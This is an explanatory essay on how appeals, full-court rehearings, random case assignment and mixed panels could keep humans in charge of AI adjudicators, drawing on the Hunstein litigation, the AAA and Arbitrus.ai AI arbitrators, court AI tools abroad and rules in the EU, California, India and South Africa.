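# Human Review of AI Decisions in Court: Appeals, Full-Court Hearings, Case Assignment and Mixed Panels

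## What do appeals, panels and case assignment do in a court, and where could an AI fit in?

Adjudication means deciding a dispute by applying rules to facts. Courts, government agencies and private arbitrators all do it. AI systems now draft rulings, recommend outcomes and, in a few settings, propose the decision itself. An AI adjudicator is a system that produces the outcome of a case, whether or not a human must approve it.

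Judges are sometimes wrong, so courts have long had ways of checking them. The main ones are appeals, panels of several judges, hearings by the full court, and rules on who gets which case. Proposals for keeping humans in charge of AI adjudicators mostly reuse these methods. The methods do different jobs, and the differences are easiest to see in a real lawsuit.

### One debt-collection letter, three courts' answers

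When Richard Hunstein did not pay a medical debt, it passed to a collection agency. The agency sent the details to a mail vendor, which put them into a form letter and mailed it to him. Hunstein sued the agency in a federal trial court in Florida, arguing that the vendor was a third party under a federal statute that restricts what debt collectors may tell third parties. He proposed to sue on behalf of everyone in his position, which helps explain why the parties fought so long over a letter. Inside Class Actions' *Eleventh Circuit Sitting En Banc Reverses Panel Decision* (2022) recounts what followed.

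Most federal trial courts assign cases to judges at random. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes the original method as shuffling a deck of 3-by-5 cards, each with a judge's name on it. Random assignment keeps lawyers from seeking out a sympathetic judge and judges from picking the cases they would like to hear, two risks that the Eastern District of Tennessee, a trial court, warns about. But some courts assign a case within the local division where the plaintiff files it, and if only one judge sits there, the plaintiff has in effect picked the judge. *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (U.S. Courts, 2024) reports that the federal judiciary's policy-making body responded in March 2024 with a policy of district-wide random selection for civil suits that seek to block or compel government action.

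The body's secretary, Judge Robert Conrad, said that assigning cases by lot also deters assignment "based on the perceived merits or abilities of a particular judge". A court that does this gives up choosing the judge best able to decide a case, as a hospital would if it assigned surgeons by lot. The alternative is subject-matter assignment, which sends a case to a judge or court based on the type of case. American courts use this method too. The Federal Circuit, a federal appeals court, hears patent appeals from the whole country.

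The trial court was the court of first instance, meaning the first to decide the case, and it dismissed Hunstein's suit because it found no violation of the statute. Hunstein appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida and two neighboring states, where a panel took the case. A panel is a small group of adjudicators, often three, who decide by majority. U.S. Courts describes the normal routine in its guide for journalists. Court staff form the panels and assign the cases at random, without the judges' involvement. The panel hears no witnesses and takes no new evidence. It works from the trial court's record, and it decides more than 80% of federal appeals on written briefs alone.

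Hunstein won before the panel, which held that he had standing, meaning an injury concrete enough to entitle him to sue, because the disclosure of his debt resembled the invasions of privacy for which courts have long allowed lawsuits. Most cases would have ended there, but one of the court's judges asked for a poll of colleagues, and a majority voted to rehear the case en banc, before all the judges of the court or a large group of them. The Eleventh Circuit's order in *Hunstein v. Preferred Collection and Management Services, Inc* (2021) lists eleven judges. In September 2022 the full court ruled against him, reasoning that the old privacy wrong required publicity and that telling a mail vendor is not publicity.

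Such hearings are rare by design. Under the appellate rule that the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) sent to Congress, en banc rehearing "is not favored" and is ordinarily reserved for conflicts with other decisions and for questions of exceptional importance. The full court sits mainly to keep the law uniform, and correcting the result in one man's case is secondary. An appeals court's rulings bind every trial court in its region, so if the panel's decision had stood, it would have allowed similar suits against any collection agency there that used a mail vendor.

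### What an appeal is for

The obvious purpose of an appeal is to correct errors, but a society could instead spend the same money on better trials to prevent them. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argued that appeals are cheap because they draw on what litigants know. The losing party often has a good idea of whether the judge was wrong. If litigants appeal bad rulings more often than sound ones, the higher court can review a large share of the mistakes while hearing only a fraction of the cases. Shavell uses the same argument to explain why the loser starts an appeal, rather than the higher court looking for cases itself.

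The argument depends on that sorting because judges on appeal can also turn a correct decision into a wrong one. *Appeals Mechanisms, Litigant Selection, and the Structure of Judicial Hierarchies* works out when another tier of appeal is worth having, based on the rate at which losers appeal wrong decisions and the rates at which the appeal corrects and introduces errors. To take an invented example, suppose losers appeal 100 decisions, 20 of them wrong, to a court that corrects 80% of the wrong ones and wrongly changes 10% of the right ones. It corrects 16 errors and adds 8. If only 5 of the 100 were wrong, the same court would correct 4 errors and add 9 or 10, so the appeals would do more harm than good even though the judges were no worse.

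All this assumes that everyone can tell what an error is. Oldfather (2010) doubts this in *Error Correction*. He points out that legal standards are often indeterminate and that courts often make law where they are supposed to find it, so in many cases it means little to call the trial court's ruling an error. He would have appeal courts settle a narrower dispute between the parties, over whether the trial court handled the case properly. Hunstein's case partly supports him. The full court adopted a test when it compared the new harm with the old wrong element by element, and it is hard to say that the panel made a mistake under a test the court had not yet adopted. Developing the law is therefore a separate purpose of appeals. Oldfather's doubt has less force in disputes over simple facts, such as whether a tenant paid the June rent.

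### How much weight the first decision gets

A reviewing court must decide how much weight to give the earlier decision. Lawyers call this the standard of review, and the outcome can depend on it.

In de novo review, a court decides the question afresh. The Ninth Circuit (2022), the appeals court for the western states, tells its judges to consider the matter "as if no decision previously had been rendered". Questions of law are reviewed this way, including whether a party has standing to sue. In deferential review, a court changes a decision only for a clear or serious error. Appeal courts defer to a trial judge's findings of fact unless they have a "definite and firm conviction that a mistake has been committed". Many questions mix law and fact because they concern whether settled facts satisfy a settled rule. The standard for these depends on whether answering them takes mainly legal or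 mainly factual work. Judges openly admit that deference can oblige them to uphold a ruling they would not have made themselves.

Why accept that? The Ninth Circuit's reason is that findings of fact usually come out of hearings at which the trial judge watched the witnesses and judged whom to believe. An AI that decides on uploaded documents has watched nobody. A human judge with the same documents is in as good a position as the machine was, and the usual case for deference on the facts largely falls away. (There may be other reasons to defer, such as a proven record of accuracy.)

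De novo review of a legal question still uses the existing record, but California gives its smallest civil claims a fuller review. Under the statute that FindLaw reproduces, a small-claims appeal is an informal new hearing before a different judicial officer. The party who owes money has 30 days to request it and pays $75, according to California Courts' *Appeal (challenge) the judge's decision*. A plaintiff who loses on the original claim cannot appeal. In the state's next tier of civil cases, the Contra Costa Superior Court warns litigants that an appeal is "NOT a new trial".

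### Accuracy and the two senses of legitimacy

Accuracy is how often decisions match the correct outcome, where anyone can establish one. Legitimacy is separate from accuracy and has two senses. It can mean that a decision-maker has the right to decide. A properly appointed judge has that right even if the judge gets a case wrong and a passer-by would have got it right. Legitimacy can also mean that the public accepts the decision-maker's right to decide, which surveys and experiments can measure. A body can have lawful authority without public acceptance, or the reverse.

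Random assignment makes sense only in light of these distinctions. A court that wanted only accuracy would send each case to the judge who decides that kind of case best. Courts assign cases at random instead because a judge picked by one side would have a weaker claim to decide, and because people would distrust the result. The Sixth Circuit holds that the perception of justice matters as much to public confidence as justice itself. The same distinctions apply to AI. Cutting an AI's error rate from 5% to 2% makes it more accurate but doesn't give it any right to decide, and people may or may not become more willing to accept its decisions.

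### Where an AI could enter

Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, described two basic ways to combine human and machine judging. The AI can assist a judge, like a permanent law clerk, or it can decide low-level cases itself and leave a human to hear the appeals. A court can also do both, with an AI deciding first and an AI-assisted human judge hearing the appeal. Hunstein's route through the courts suggests more ways to combine them.

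1. Assigning cases. Drawing lots takes no intelligence, as the deck of cards shows. Sorting cases by subject or difficulty does, and whoever writes the sorting rule acquires some of the power that the lot took away.
2. Drafting. The judge decides and the AI writes the ruling. If the draft arrives before the judge has made up her mind, it works as a recommendation.
3. Recommending. The AI proposes an outcome and a judge must act before it takes effect, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. A judge who departs from the proposal overrides it. The standing worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.
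4. Deciding first. The AI is the court of first instance, and its ruling stands unless someone appeals.
5. Voting. On a mixed panel at least one seat belongs to a human and at least one to an AI system.
6. Checking. The AI reads decisions that humans or other machines have made, and flags those that look wrong.

A single model could do several of these jobs, which would save money but add some risk. If the model that decided a case also advises the judge who hears the appeal, its advice may repeat any mistake in the original decision.

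AI may also have a slower effect on how the law develops. Crootof warns that writing rules into software makes them more permanent and the law harder to change. In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, Re and Solow-Niederman (2019) expect AI to shift courts toward standard rules and away from case-by-case moral judgment. Both concerns matter for appeals as a source of new law, because human judges can develop the law only in the cases that reach them.

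### Ten thousand small claims

Suppose a small-claims court receives 10,000 cases a year and an AI makes the first decision in each. If the AI is wrong in 5% of them, it makes 500 wrong rulings and 9,500 right ones. These figures are hypothetical, but they make it easier to compare designs.

The simplest safeguard would be for a human to reread every case. At half an hour each, 10,000 cases would take 5,000 hours, or roughly three judges working full time. A court could manage that, but it would lose much of what the AI had saved. At a million cases a year, the AI would need more computing power and the court would need about 300 judges to reread its decisions. Half of the central difficulty is that an AI can decide far more cases than people can reread, so people must choose which ones to review without knowing which rulings are wrong. An audit sample (decisions drawn at random for an independent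 second look, whether or not anyone complained) would turn up about ten wrong rulings in every 200. That is enough to estimate the error rate, but it would leave nearly all the wrong rulings uncorrected. Appeals may find more, but only in cases where the loser is able to appeal. If half of the 500 errors went against plaintiffs, California's rule against appeals by plaintiffs would leave 250 people with no appeal.

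The other problem is that an AI repeats its mistakes. Suppose that 300 of the 10,000 cases depend on one rule about the return of rental deposits, and the AI misreads it. It gets all 300 wrong, and they make up most of the year's errors. If ten human judges heard 30 of those cases each and one misread the rule, only 30 would be wrong. The other nine judges would be ruling the other way, so a lawyer or a clerk would eventually notice the conflict. Human judges can share a misreading too, since they went to similar law schools and read the same precedents. Mistakes that several decision-makers tend to make in the same cases are called correlated errors, and one system deciding every case is the extreme form. Its rulings all agree, so there is no conflict to alert anyone to the mistake.

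Repetition also has an advantage that no bench of human judges can offer, because once somebody finds the misreading, the court can correct it for every future case and, if its rules allow, reopen all 300 old ones. But assigning appeals at random can make the misreading harder to find. If 30 of the 300 losers appeal and the court assigns their appeals by lot among ten judges, each judge sees about three, and three odd rulings about deposits may not look like a pattern.

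## Where do AI systems already draft or decide cases, and what must a human still do?

The small-claims court with an AI judge is invented. The closest real system belongs to a private body, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), and is used in arbitration, where two parties agree by contract to have someone outside the courts decide their dispute. Courts normally enforce the decision, called an award. Public courts have been more cautious. Their AI systems mostly sort cases and draft text, and official rules leave the decision to a judge. However, a litigant who suspects that a machine made the decision has almost no way to prove it.

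### The AAA's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) opened its AI arbitrator on November 3, 2025, for construction disputes that have two parties and need no witnesses. The system was trained on more than 1,500 past construction awards, according to *The Silicon Arbiter* (Evans, 2026), an article on whether courts can enforce awards made by AI. In mid-2026 the AAA still offered it only for such cases, although it had promised to add other industries and larger claims in its launch notice, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025).

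Suppose a drywall subcontractor claims $40,000 from a builder. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the subcontractor files online and pays $2,500, and the builder has ten business days to agree to the procedure. If the builder refuses and the contract calls for AAA arbitration, the case goes to an ordinary arbitrator. If the builder agrees, the two sides take turns filing their arguments and evidence, with ten business days for each round.

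The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator summarizes each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries. It then writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues, and the parties can comment on it. The parties don't see the later steps, which the association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes. The AI summarizes the key issues for a human arbitrator, who can edit the summaries. It then analyzes each issue, and the arbitrator can send back comments. Finally, it drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing and issuing it.

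Under the AAA's rules, parties who opt in consent to have the AI "make a preliminary decision", but on its website the AAA presents the AI as mainly an analytical and summarizing tool. The description in the rules is more accurate, because a draft award names a winner and a sum, which makes this an AI adjudicator with a human in the loop.

The rules also have the AI choose the human arbitrator from the AAA's roster, but they give no criteria for the choice. If a party objects on grounds such as bias, the AAA removes the arbitrator and the AI picks another. The system under review therefore selects its own reviewer, the kind of arrangement American courts avoid by drawing lots, although the AI may only be matching expertise and free dates.

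Once the arbitrator signs the award, the parties can ask only to correct clerical, typographical or arithmetical errors. They never see the draft, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator changed it. The AAA could publish how often signed awards differ from the drafts across all its cases.

Parties have been slow to try the system. It had produced no award by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (Simson, 2026) found many lawyers reluctant to be first. The savings advertised by the American Arbitration Association (AAA), 20–25% in time and 35–45% in cost, therefore warrant some caution. Nearly the same figures appear in the AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, which dates from October 2025, before the launch, and attributes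 them to early testing. The AAA has also projected that a typical case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, according to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*. That would be a cut of about 44% at the midpoints, roughly double the advertised time saving. The two estimates may cover different kinds of case, but neither can be based on a record of decided disputes.

### Arbitrus.ai, where the human mostly signs

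Fortuna Arbitration, an American startup, launched a rival system called Arbitrus.ai in February 2025. According to LawNext's *Is Arbitrus.ai the First True AI Judge* (2025), the company claimed that the system could fully replace human arbitrators, decide a case within 72 hours and cut the cost from an average of $100,000 to $10,000.

The evidence for Arbitrus.ai comes from its sellers. In *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) ran the system on 100 hypothetical disputes and graded its opinions. They found no hallucinations (invented cases or facts), no incomplete responses and two sources that did not support the point. A ruling can pass all three checks and still misjudge who was telling the truth. The tenfold saving also depends on the case being large. For a dispute worth less than $75,000, the paper estimates that an efficient human arbitrator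 would cost $10,500 (21 hours at $500 an hour) and Arbitrus.ai about half that.

At the $500 hourly rate, the AAA's $2,500 would buy at most five hours of an arbitrator's time, and less after the AAA takes its own fees. The arbitrator must finish within five business days of the parties' deadline for comments. An arbitrator could properly read a short file within those limits, but probably not a long one.

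Under Fortuna Arbitration's (2025) rules, Arbitrus.ai makes the award and a human agent of the company signs it "on behalf of Arbitrus.ai". The company may have a person check the machine's work first, but it must do so only for rulings on certain early motions, such as a motion to dismiss. The rules don't require a person to check an award made after a full hearing.

The loser in an Arbitrus.ai case can appeal to a human inside the company on the grounds that the AI broke the procedural rules, invented a case or fact, applied an irrelevant rule, or relied on an irrelevant source. The human reviews alleged inventions de novo but defers more to the AI on irrelevant rules and sources. The loser cannot appeal on the ground that the AI misread the evidence. In the company's example, a video shows somebody breaking a vase, but the face is obscured. If the AI finds the video good enough, the loser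 cannot appeal that finding. If an appeal succeeds, the human can correct the award or order a new trial, but cannot reverse the decision on the merits.

Fortuna Arbitration also reserves the right to sell either party a prediction of how Arbitrus.ai would rule before a case begins. The AAA has a similar product, the Resolution Simulator, which runs on its AI arbitrator and works from one side's submission. With an AI adjudicator, a party can easily test an argument and revise it until it wins, which no litigant can do with a human judge. The side that can afford more tests gains an advantage unrelated to the merits.

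### Would an American court enforce an award that no human made?

Under the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA) of 1925, the winner of an arbitration can ask a court to confirm the award, which turns it into a judgment that can be enforced against the loser. The court must confirm the award unless it finds one of a few defects. The main ones, listed in Section 10, are fraud or corruption and arbitrators who were evidently partial, committed misconduct or exceeded their powers. Congress did not define "arbitrator", which leaves open whether a machine can be one.

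Evans argues that a machine cannot make an enforceable award under the Federal Arbitration Act, even if both parties agree to it. The Supreme Court now holds that a statute's meaning is fixed when Congress enacts it, and in 1925, when Congress passed the Act, an arbitrator was a person. Evans also relies on section 10, which lets courts set aside awards for defects such as partiality, corruption and misconduct. He argues that these are human failings, so if a machine could make an award, courts couldn't set it aside for many of the errors machines typically make, such as hallucinations. Evans also argues that enforcing such awards would be so large a change that Congress would have to authorize it expressly, though the doctrine he borrows has traditionally limited government agencies.

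Letters Blogatory's *The Robot Arbitrator Can’t Issue Confirmable Awards* reaches the same result by a plainer route. Law dictionaries of the period defined an arbitrator as a person, and the Act has arbitrators sign summonses and witnesses attend before them. Parties cannot rewrite the Act by contract, as the Supreme Court has held on another point, so they cannot stretch the word "arbitrator" either. (This is less independent support than it seems, because the blogger and Evans began by writing an article together.)

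Other scholars disagree. Szalai, in *Stranger Disputes*, concludes from the Act's history, policy and text that an AI arbitrator's award should be binding and final. Szalai reaches this conclusion despite thinking that arbitration clauses already block access to the courts in a troubling way. Broyde and Mei (2024), in *Don't Kill the Baby!*, likewise argue that the Act lets parties choose AI arbitration by contract.

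Evans overstates the argument from section 10. Nobody can bribe a program, but a party can forge documents to win an award from one, and a program can exceed its powers by ruling on an issue nobody submitted. The dictionary argument is harder to answer under the Supreme Court's current method of reading statutes. But American courts have long favored arbitration, and Letters Blogatory concedes that they sometimes give the parties' wishes too much weight. An award made without a human arbitrator is probably unenforceable under the FAA. Until a court or Congress settles the question, the winner must rely on the loser to pay voluntarily.

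The AAA's procedure has a stronger legal basis. Evans focuses on whether a human is legally responsible for the award, and Letters Blogatory considers the AAA's arrangement "probably (though not certainly)" consistent with the Act. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, says in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* that enforceability becomes questionable when no human ultimately signs off. A human does sign Arbitrus.ai's awards, but a person who signs on the machine's behalf, perhaps without having read the file, has hardly made the decision.

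Courts have begun to hear cases in which parties who chose a human arbitrator suspect that AI did the work instead. *LaPaglia v. Valve* was the first American case about whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has outsourced his role. A Canadian court set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance without glaring signs like hallucinations.

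### Courts use AI to sort and draft

The local court in Frankfurt, home to Germany's busiest airport, receives thousands of claims a year from passengers whose flights were late or canceled. The claims are similar because European law sets the compensation at €250, €400 or €600, mainly by distance, and the parties usually argue about the length of the delay or its cause. The court tested a prototype called Frauke, a German acronym for an electronic judgment configurator, which IBM helped build. Frauke extracts the flight details from the parties' filings and suggests passages from earlier judgments, but the judge decides who wins. In Stuttgart, a related system called OLGA sorts appeals over diesel emissions so that judges can handle similar ones together.

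Brazil's Supreme Federal Court uses AI to sort appeals and to draft documents. Victor, a system it developed with the University of Brasília, matches incoming appeals to legal issues the court has already marked as having general importance. MARIA, introduced in December 2024, drafts summaries and case reports. Sorting does not decide an appeal, but it can affect the result. An appeal matched to the wrong issue may get the same result as cases it does not resemble, and the lawyers may have to notice the mistake themselves. A March 2025 resolution of Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, requires human supervision of such systems and keeps judges responsible for what they sign.

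Chinese courts have taken drafting further. In 2024 the intermediate court in Shenzhen introduced a system, built on a large language model, that assists judges from the filing of a case to the draft judgment. Chinese courts also use software to assign cases to judges. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court had already said that AI may not replace the judge in deciding cases and that its output is for reference only.

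That limit is hard to apply to a full draft, which comes with an outcome and reasons and so works as a recommendation if the judge reads it before deciding. Frauke avoids some of this difficulty because the judge picks the result. Two English uses avoid nearly all of it because the AI is used only after the judge has finished. Cripps' *AI in the family courts* (2026) describes a 2026 case about the care of a child in which Judge Hesford appended two simpler versions of her judgment for parents with learning difficulties. A secure system based on Microsoft Copilot produced them from the full text. Other judges write their judgments in the normal way and then take an AI's suggestions on how to anonymize them, according to New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026).

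Estonia does not have an AI judge, although it is the best-known example of a country said to have one. *Wired* magazine reported in March 2019 that the Estonian justice ministry had asked for a "robot judge" to decide claims of less than €7,000, and scholars and journalists have repeated the story since. In February 2022 the ministry published a denial, saying that it was not developing an AI judge to replace human ones, for small claims or in general, and that there had never been such a project. It said it was looking for ways to automate procedural steps to reduce the courts' workload.

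### What the rules reserve to a human

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems as high-risk if they help a court research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The category includes similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, so it would probably cover a European version of the AAA's system. It excludes purely administrative tools, such as those that anonymize judgments. High-risk systems are legal, but their makers must design them so that a person can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard or override their output. According to the Act's preamble, the final decision must remain a human one, but a preamble only guides courts in interpreting a law and creates no duty of its own. The design duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission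 proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal effects that are based solely on automated processing. There are exceptions for some contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that national or EU law authorizes with suitable safeguards. The regulation therefore does not rule out having a machine decide parking fines, for example, if a legislature authorizes it with enough protection.

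The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, because any human signature, even one given without review, would take a decision outside the article. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing an automated credit score is itself a solely automated decision if the lender who receives the score relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a court ruling might still count as solely automated if the judge simply accepted and signed what an AI system produced.

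Rule 10.430 of the California Rules of Court, in force since September 1, 2025, requires courts to adopt a policy on generative AI if they allow its use. The policy must cover matters such as confidentiality, bias and accuracy. The rule applies to court staff, but it applies to judges only in tasks other than deciding cases. A separate standard covers judges' use of AI in deciding cases, but it only makes recommendations. The state's Senate Bill 574 is stricter about arbitrators. The version that the Senate passed in January 2026 would forbid them to delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI, which could well include drafting an award.

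In July 2025, India's Kerala High Court told the trial courts under it never to use AI to reach findings, relief or judgments. On June 3, 2026, the Supreme Court of India moved from scattered guidance of this kind toward general regulations. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* still described those regulations as a draft that September.

According to these texts, a human must decide, but there is much less in them about how much of the file that person must read or how anyone else would know whether they had read it.

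### When a litigant suspects that a machine decided

A South African case shows how little a litigant can establish even with strong evidence. A divorced father wanted to move his two children to a cheaper school. An acting judge refused, ordered that they stay where they were, and made that order effective during his further appeals. Shortly before the father's challenge was heard, his lawyers gave the court a list of errors in the acting judge's judgment. Some citations led to the wrong cases, some quotations combined passages from different judgments, and one case, cited five times, did not exist. The other side agreed that the errors were real, and a senior law librarian confirmed them.

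In the High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026), two of the three judges dismissed the appeal because the order was right, and they expressly declined to discuss AI. Counsel for both parents had accepted that the errors did not make the order void. Commentators often cite the case as holding that a judge may not delegate a decision to AI, but the court did not hold that.

The third judge, Opperman, agreed with the result and wrote separately. AI was the most plausible source of the fictitious case, but Opperman made no finding that the acting judge had used it. In a much-quoted passage, Opperman said that if the evidence had shown that the reasoning was AI-generated and "the true decision maker was a machine", the judge would have found a breach of the father's constitutional right to a hearing before a court. Because the outcome did not depend on this remark, it does not bind later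 courts, though it may persuade them. Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* calls it the first South African judicial statement that adjudication by machine would be unconstitutional, as far as the law firm can establish.

The condition will be hard to meet. A fake citation suggests that AI wrote some of the text, but it doesn't show who chose the outcome. A judge who adopted a chatbot's conclusion and checked every citation might produce a cleaner judgment than one who decided the case with care and then let a chatbot fill in the authorities. As Webber Wentzel explains, South African law keeps a judge's deliberations confidential and presumes that judges honor their oath unless there is cogent evidence to the contrary. The best evidence would be in the drafts, which litigants cannot see.

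A duty to disclose AI use would help, but few judges have one. Guidance for judges in England and Wales does not generally require them to describe their preparatory work, and under New Zealand's guidance they need not disclose the use of a chatbot. By contrast, the Council of Europe's guidelines of December 2025 give parties a right to know which elements of a decision were prepared with help from generative AI. Webber Wentzel found no binding instrument anywhere that requires such disclosure, although South Africa's draft policy would, according to press reports. In arbitration under the AAA's rules, the parties give up some possible evidence of AI use because they agree not to call the arbitrator or AAA staff to testify about the case.

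In the United States, judicial immunity can block a lawsuit against a judge over the alleged use of AI. T. Matthew Phillips, a lawyer representing himself, sued a Nevada judge, Mari Parlade, over rulings in his family court case. He alleged that she had relied wholly on AI, so the rulings were not judicial acts and she was not immune from suit. A federal court permanently dismissed the case on August 12, 2026. Judges are immune even for malicious or mistaken rulings, unless they act with no jurisdiction at all or do something that isn't judicial in nature. The court reasoned that issuing a ruling in a pending case is a normal judicial function and that the alleged use of AI did not change that.

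The court held only that a litigant cannot sue judges for letting AI decide a case. It did not approve of the practice. It took the allegation as Phillips made it and never found that Parlade had used AI. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*, points out that no fact in the decision supports the claim.

The litigant can still appeal or complain to the body that disciplines judges, but a complaint normally leaves the ruling in place even if the judge is punished. The history of judicial immunity points to appeal as the remedy, because English law came to protect judges from suits by disappointed litigants once those litigants could turn to a higher court. If the higher court reviews the case de novo, the litigant need not prove who or what wrote the first ruling. If its review is deferential, a litigant who suspects that the judge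 never weighed the evidence must persuade the court not to defer. In the Johannesburg case, three human judges considered the matter afresh and thought the order was right, and the father's children stayed at their school.

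## Which decisions should go to machines and which to judges?

A lawsuit involves many decisions, although rules that reserve "the decision" for a human treat it as a single act. A court has to establish what happened, choose the legal rule that governs it, apply that rule and sometimes make a new one. It could give some of this work to an AI and keep the rest for judges. The difficulty is dividing the work so that people stay in control of the outcome, and then maintaining that division.

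### Two ways to divide the work

In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, Re and Solow-Niederman distinguish two ways to divide work between humans and machines. In one, they share a single stage of the case, as when a judge consults a computer's risk score to set bail or edits a ruling that an AI has drafted. In the other, they do separate work. A legislature can divide this work by subject, for example by forbidding automated judging in criminal cases and allowing it elsewhere. It can also divide it by task. A machine might find the facts and a judge apply the law to them. In appeal courts, judges might make the rules and machines apply them.

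A rule that assigns cases to machines or judges by subject is easy to enforce, because anyone can tell a criminal charge from a contract claim. But it is also crude, since a ban on automated criminal judging would guarantee a human judge to a man facing a small fine for shoplifting but not to a family facing eviction. A rule that divides the tasks within a case can be more precise, but it is harder to check whether anyone has broken it.

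Both forms reflect a contrast between two ideals of justice. Equitable justice, as Re and Solow-Niederman call it, depends on discretionary moral judgment, so a judge may look at the particular defendant and show mercy. Codified justice puts standardization above discretion. Courts have always mixed the two. A parking fine from a printed schedule is codified, and a shorter sentence for a defendant who seems truly sorry is equitable. The obvious division gives machines the codified work and judges the equitable work. Re and Solow-Niederman think some division of labor may be the best response, but they expect machines to take over more of the judges' work over time, wherever the line is drawn.

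Decisions can drift from judges to machines without anyone breaking the rules. An AI works from recorded data, which capture remorse poorly. Suppose machines come to judge the measurable parts of murder cases cheaply and accurately. A human would still have to answer any moral question, such as whether the killer acted with a "malignant heart", in the old phrase. That question would begin to look like a costly delay, and sooner or later a reformer would propose defining murder without it. The machine would still do only codified work, as the original division required, but there would be more of it.

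Re and Solow-Niederman doubt that a statute or even a constitutional rule would stop this. A precise rule goes out of date, and judges who apply a flexible one feel the same pressure as everyone else. They put more hope in institutions with a permanent role in choosing and overseeing the software. They cite Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which consulted independent ethicists before it adopted a tool to screen child welfare calls.

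This 2019 forecast rests on argument rather than data. Its direction is plausible, because legal systems were limiting mercy in sentencing for the sake of uniformity long before AI. That history suggests AI would speed up the trend more than cause it.

### How much judges have already handed over

In 1982 U.S. Supreme Court Justice Lewis Powell warned that overloaded federal courts were moving toward "wholesale justice", in which staff process cases in bulk. *Managerial Courts* (Engstrom, Marcus and Setzer, 2026) shows that state courts have since gone much further. In Miami-Dade County, Florida, foreclosure filings rose within a few years from about 9,500 to more than 121,000. Judge Jennifer Bailey concluded in 2009 that her court could not "judge our way out". The court hired case managers to read each file first and attach a sheet flagging legal problems for whichever judge got it. An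 AI that summarizes a file for a judge does much the same job.

In many housing courts, an official called a commissioner announces the cases, sends landlord and tenant into the hallway to negotiate, and enters a judgment if they reach an agreement. Some of these courts summon a judge only when the talks fail, for a trial that often lasts minutes. Commissioners in Utah recommend orders, which a judge often reviews only briefly, while those in Arizona exercise full judicial powers. By some estimates, certain family courts resolve as many as 90% of their cases without a judge's direct involvement. Engstrom and colleagues say nobody has rigorously measured how much courts delegate, and perhaps nobody could.

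Courts also delegate the sorting of cases. Dozens of them assign each new case to a track, typically simple, standard or complex, which sets the deadlines and limits how much evidence each side can demand from the other. Staff usually do the sorting with the help of online forms, and several courts are trying out AI for it. A tenant whose complicated case is assigned to the simple track may lose because she had no right to request a document she needed.

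When a defendant never responds to a lawsuit, the court can enter a default judgment, which lets the plaintiff win without a hearing and sometimes without a judge. In Los Angeles, about 12,000 eviction orders a year follow a default, 57% of the total. Clerks there estimate that reviewing eviction defaults takes at least 6,000 hours a year, or about half an hour each. The court has a prototype AI that flags defects in the landlord's papers, such as failure to deliver the lawsuit properly or a demand for attorneys' fees that the lease does not allow. In a blinded simulation with nearly 70 law students, those with the tool worked significantly faster and more accurately than those without it.

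For those 12,000 tenants, the realistic choice is between a hurried clerk and a hurried clerk with software. Insisting that only a judge may decide would protect a judge's attention that most of them never had. But someone has to tell even this modest tool which defects to look for, and that choice will decide some cases. Courts disagree about how far they may help an absent defendant. For example, a court in Vermont may point out on its own initiative that the plaintiff sued too late, but a court in North Carolina may not.

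### Promoting the machine from clerk to judge

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues that an AI that assists judges should be allowed to decide cases once it has proved good enough. It would first write the opinion a judge has asked for, and later propose the result as well, which is roughly what the AAA's AI arbitrator does now. Volokh would let it decide if judges almost never needed to revise its drafts and if, in a blind comparison, its opinions persuaded expert readers at least as often as human judges' opinions did.

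Volokh compares this promotion to a law firm making an associate a partner. While she is an associate, a partner reviews each brief she writes. Then the firm makes one overall judgment about her work, and the reviewing largely stops. Volokh calls this a move from "retail" to "wholesale" evaluation. Powell had earlier used the word "wholesale" as a complaint.

Volokh has good reasons for wanting to remove the human reviewer. A person who can change every draft can bring in prejudices about race, sex or class, or favor a lawyer who donated to her election campaign. Review also takes time and money. Litigants might even get fuller explanations from an AI, because people have no reason to trust its character and would demand written reasons each time. Busy human judges often rule in one line. Volokh would start with arbitration, where the parties consent. He accepts that giving an AI the powers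 of a federal judge would take a constitutional amendment, and that the public may want to keep the most controversial questions for humans.

Suppose a court hears 10,000 cases a year and its judges change 2% of an AI's drafts. If the AI were promoted and case-by-case review ended, 200 rulings a year would stand that a judge would have changed. If each draft takes half an hour to read, judges read for 25 hours for every draft they change. That much reading is not worthwhile for a $300 debt, but it arguably is when a family's home is at stake. An error rate low enough to justify promotion in one kind of case may therefore be too high in another.

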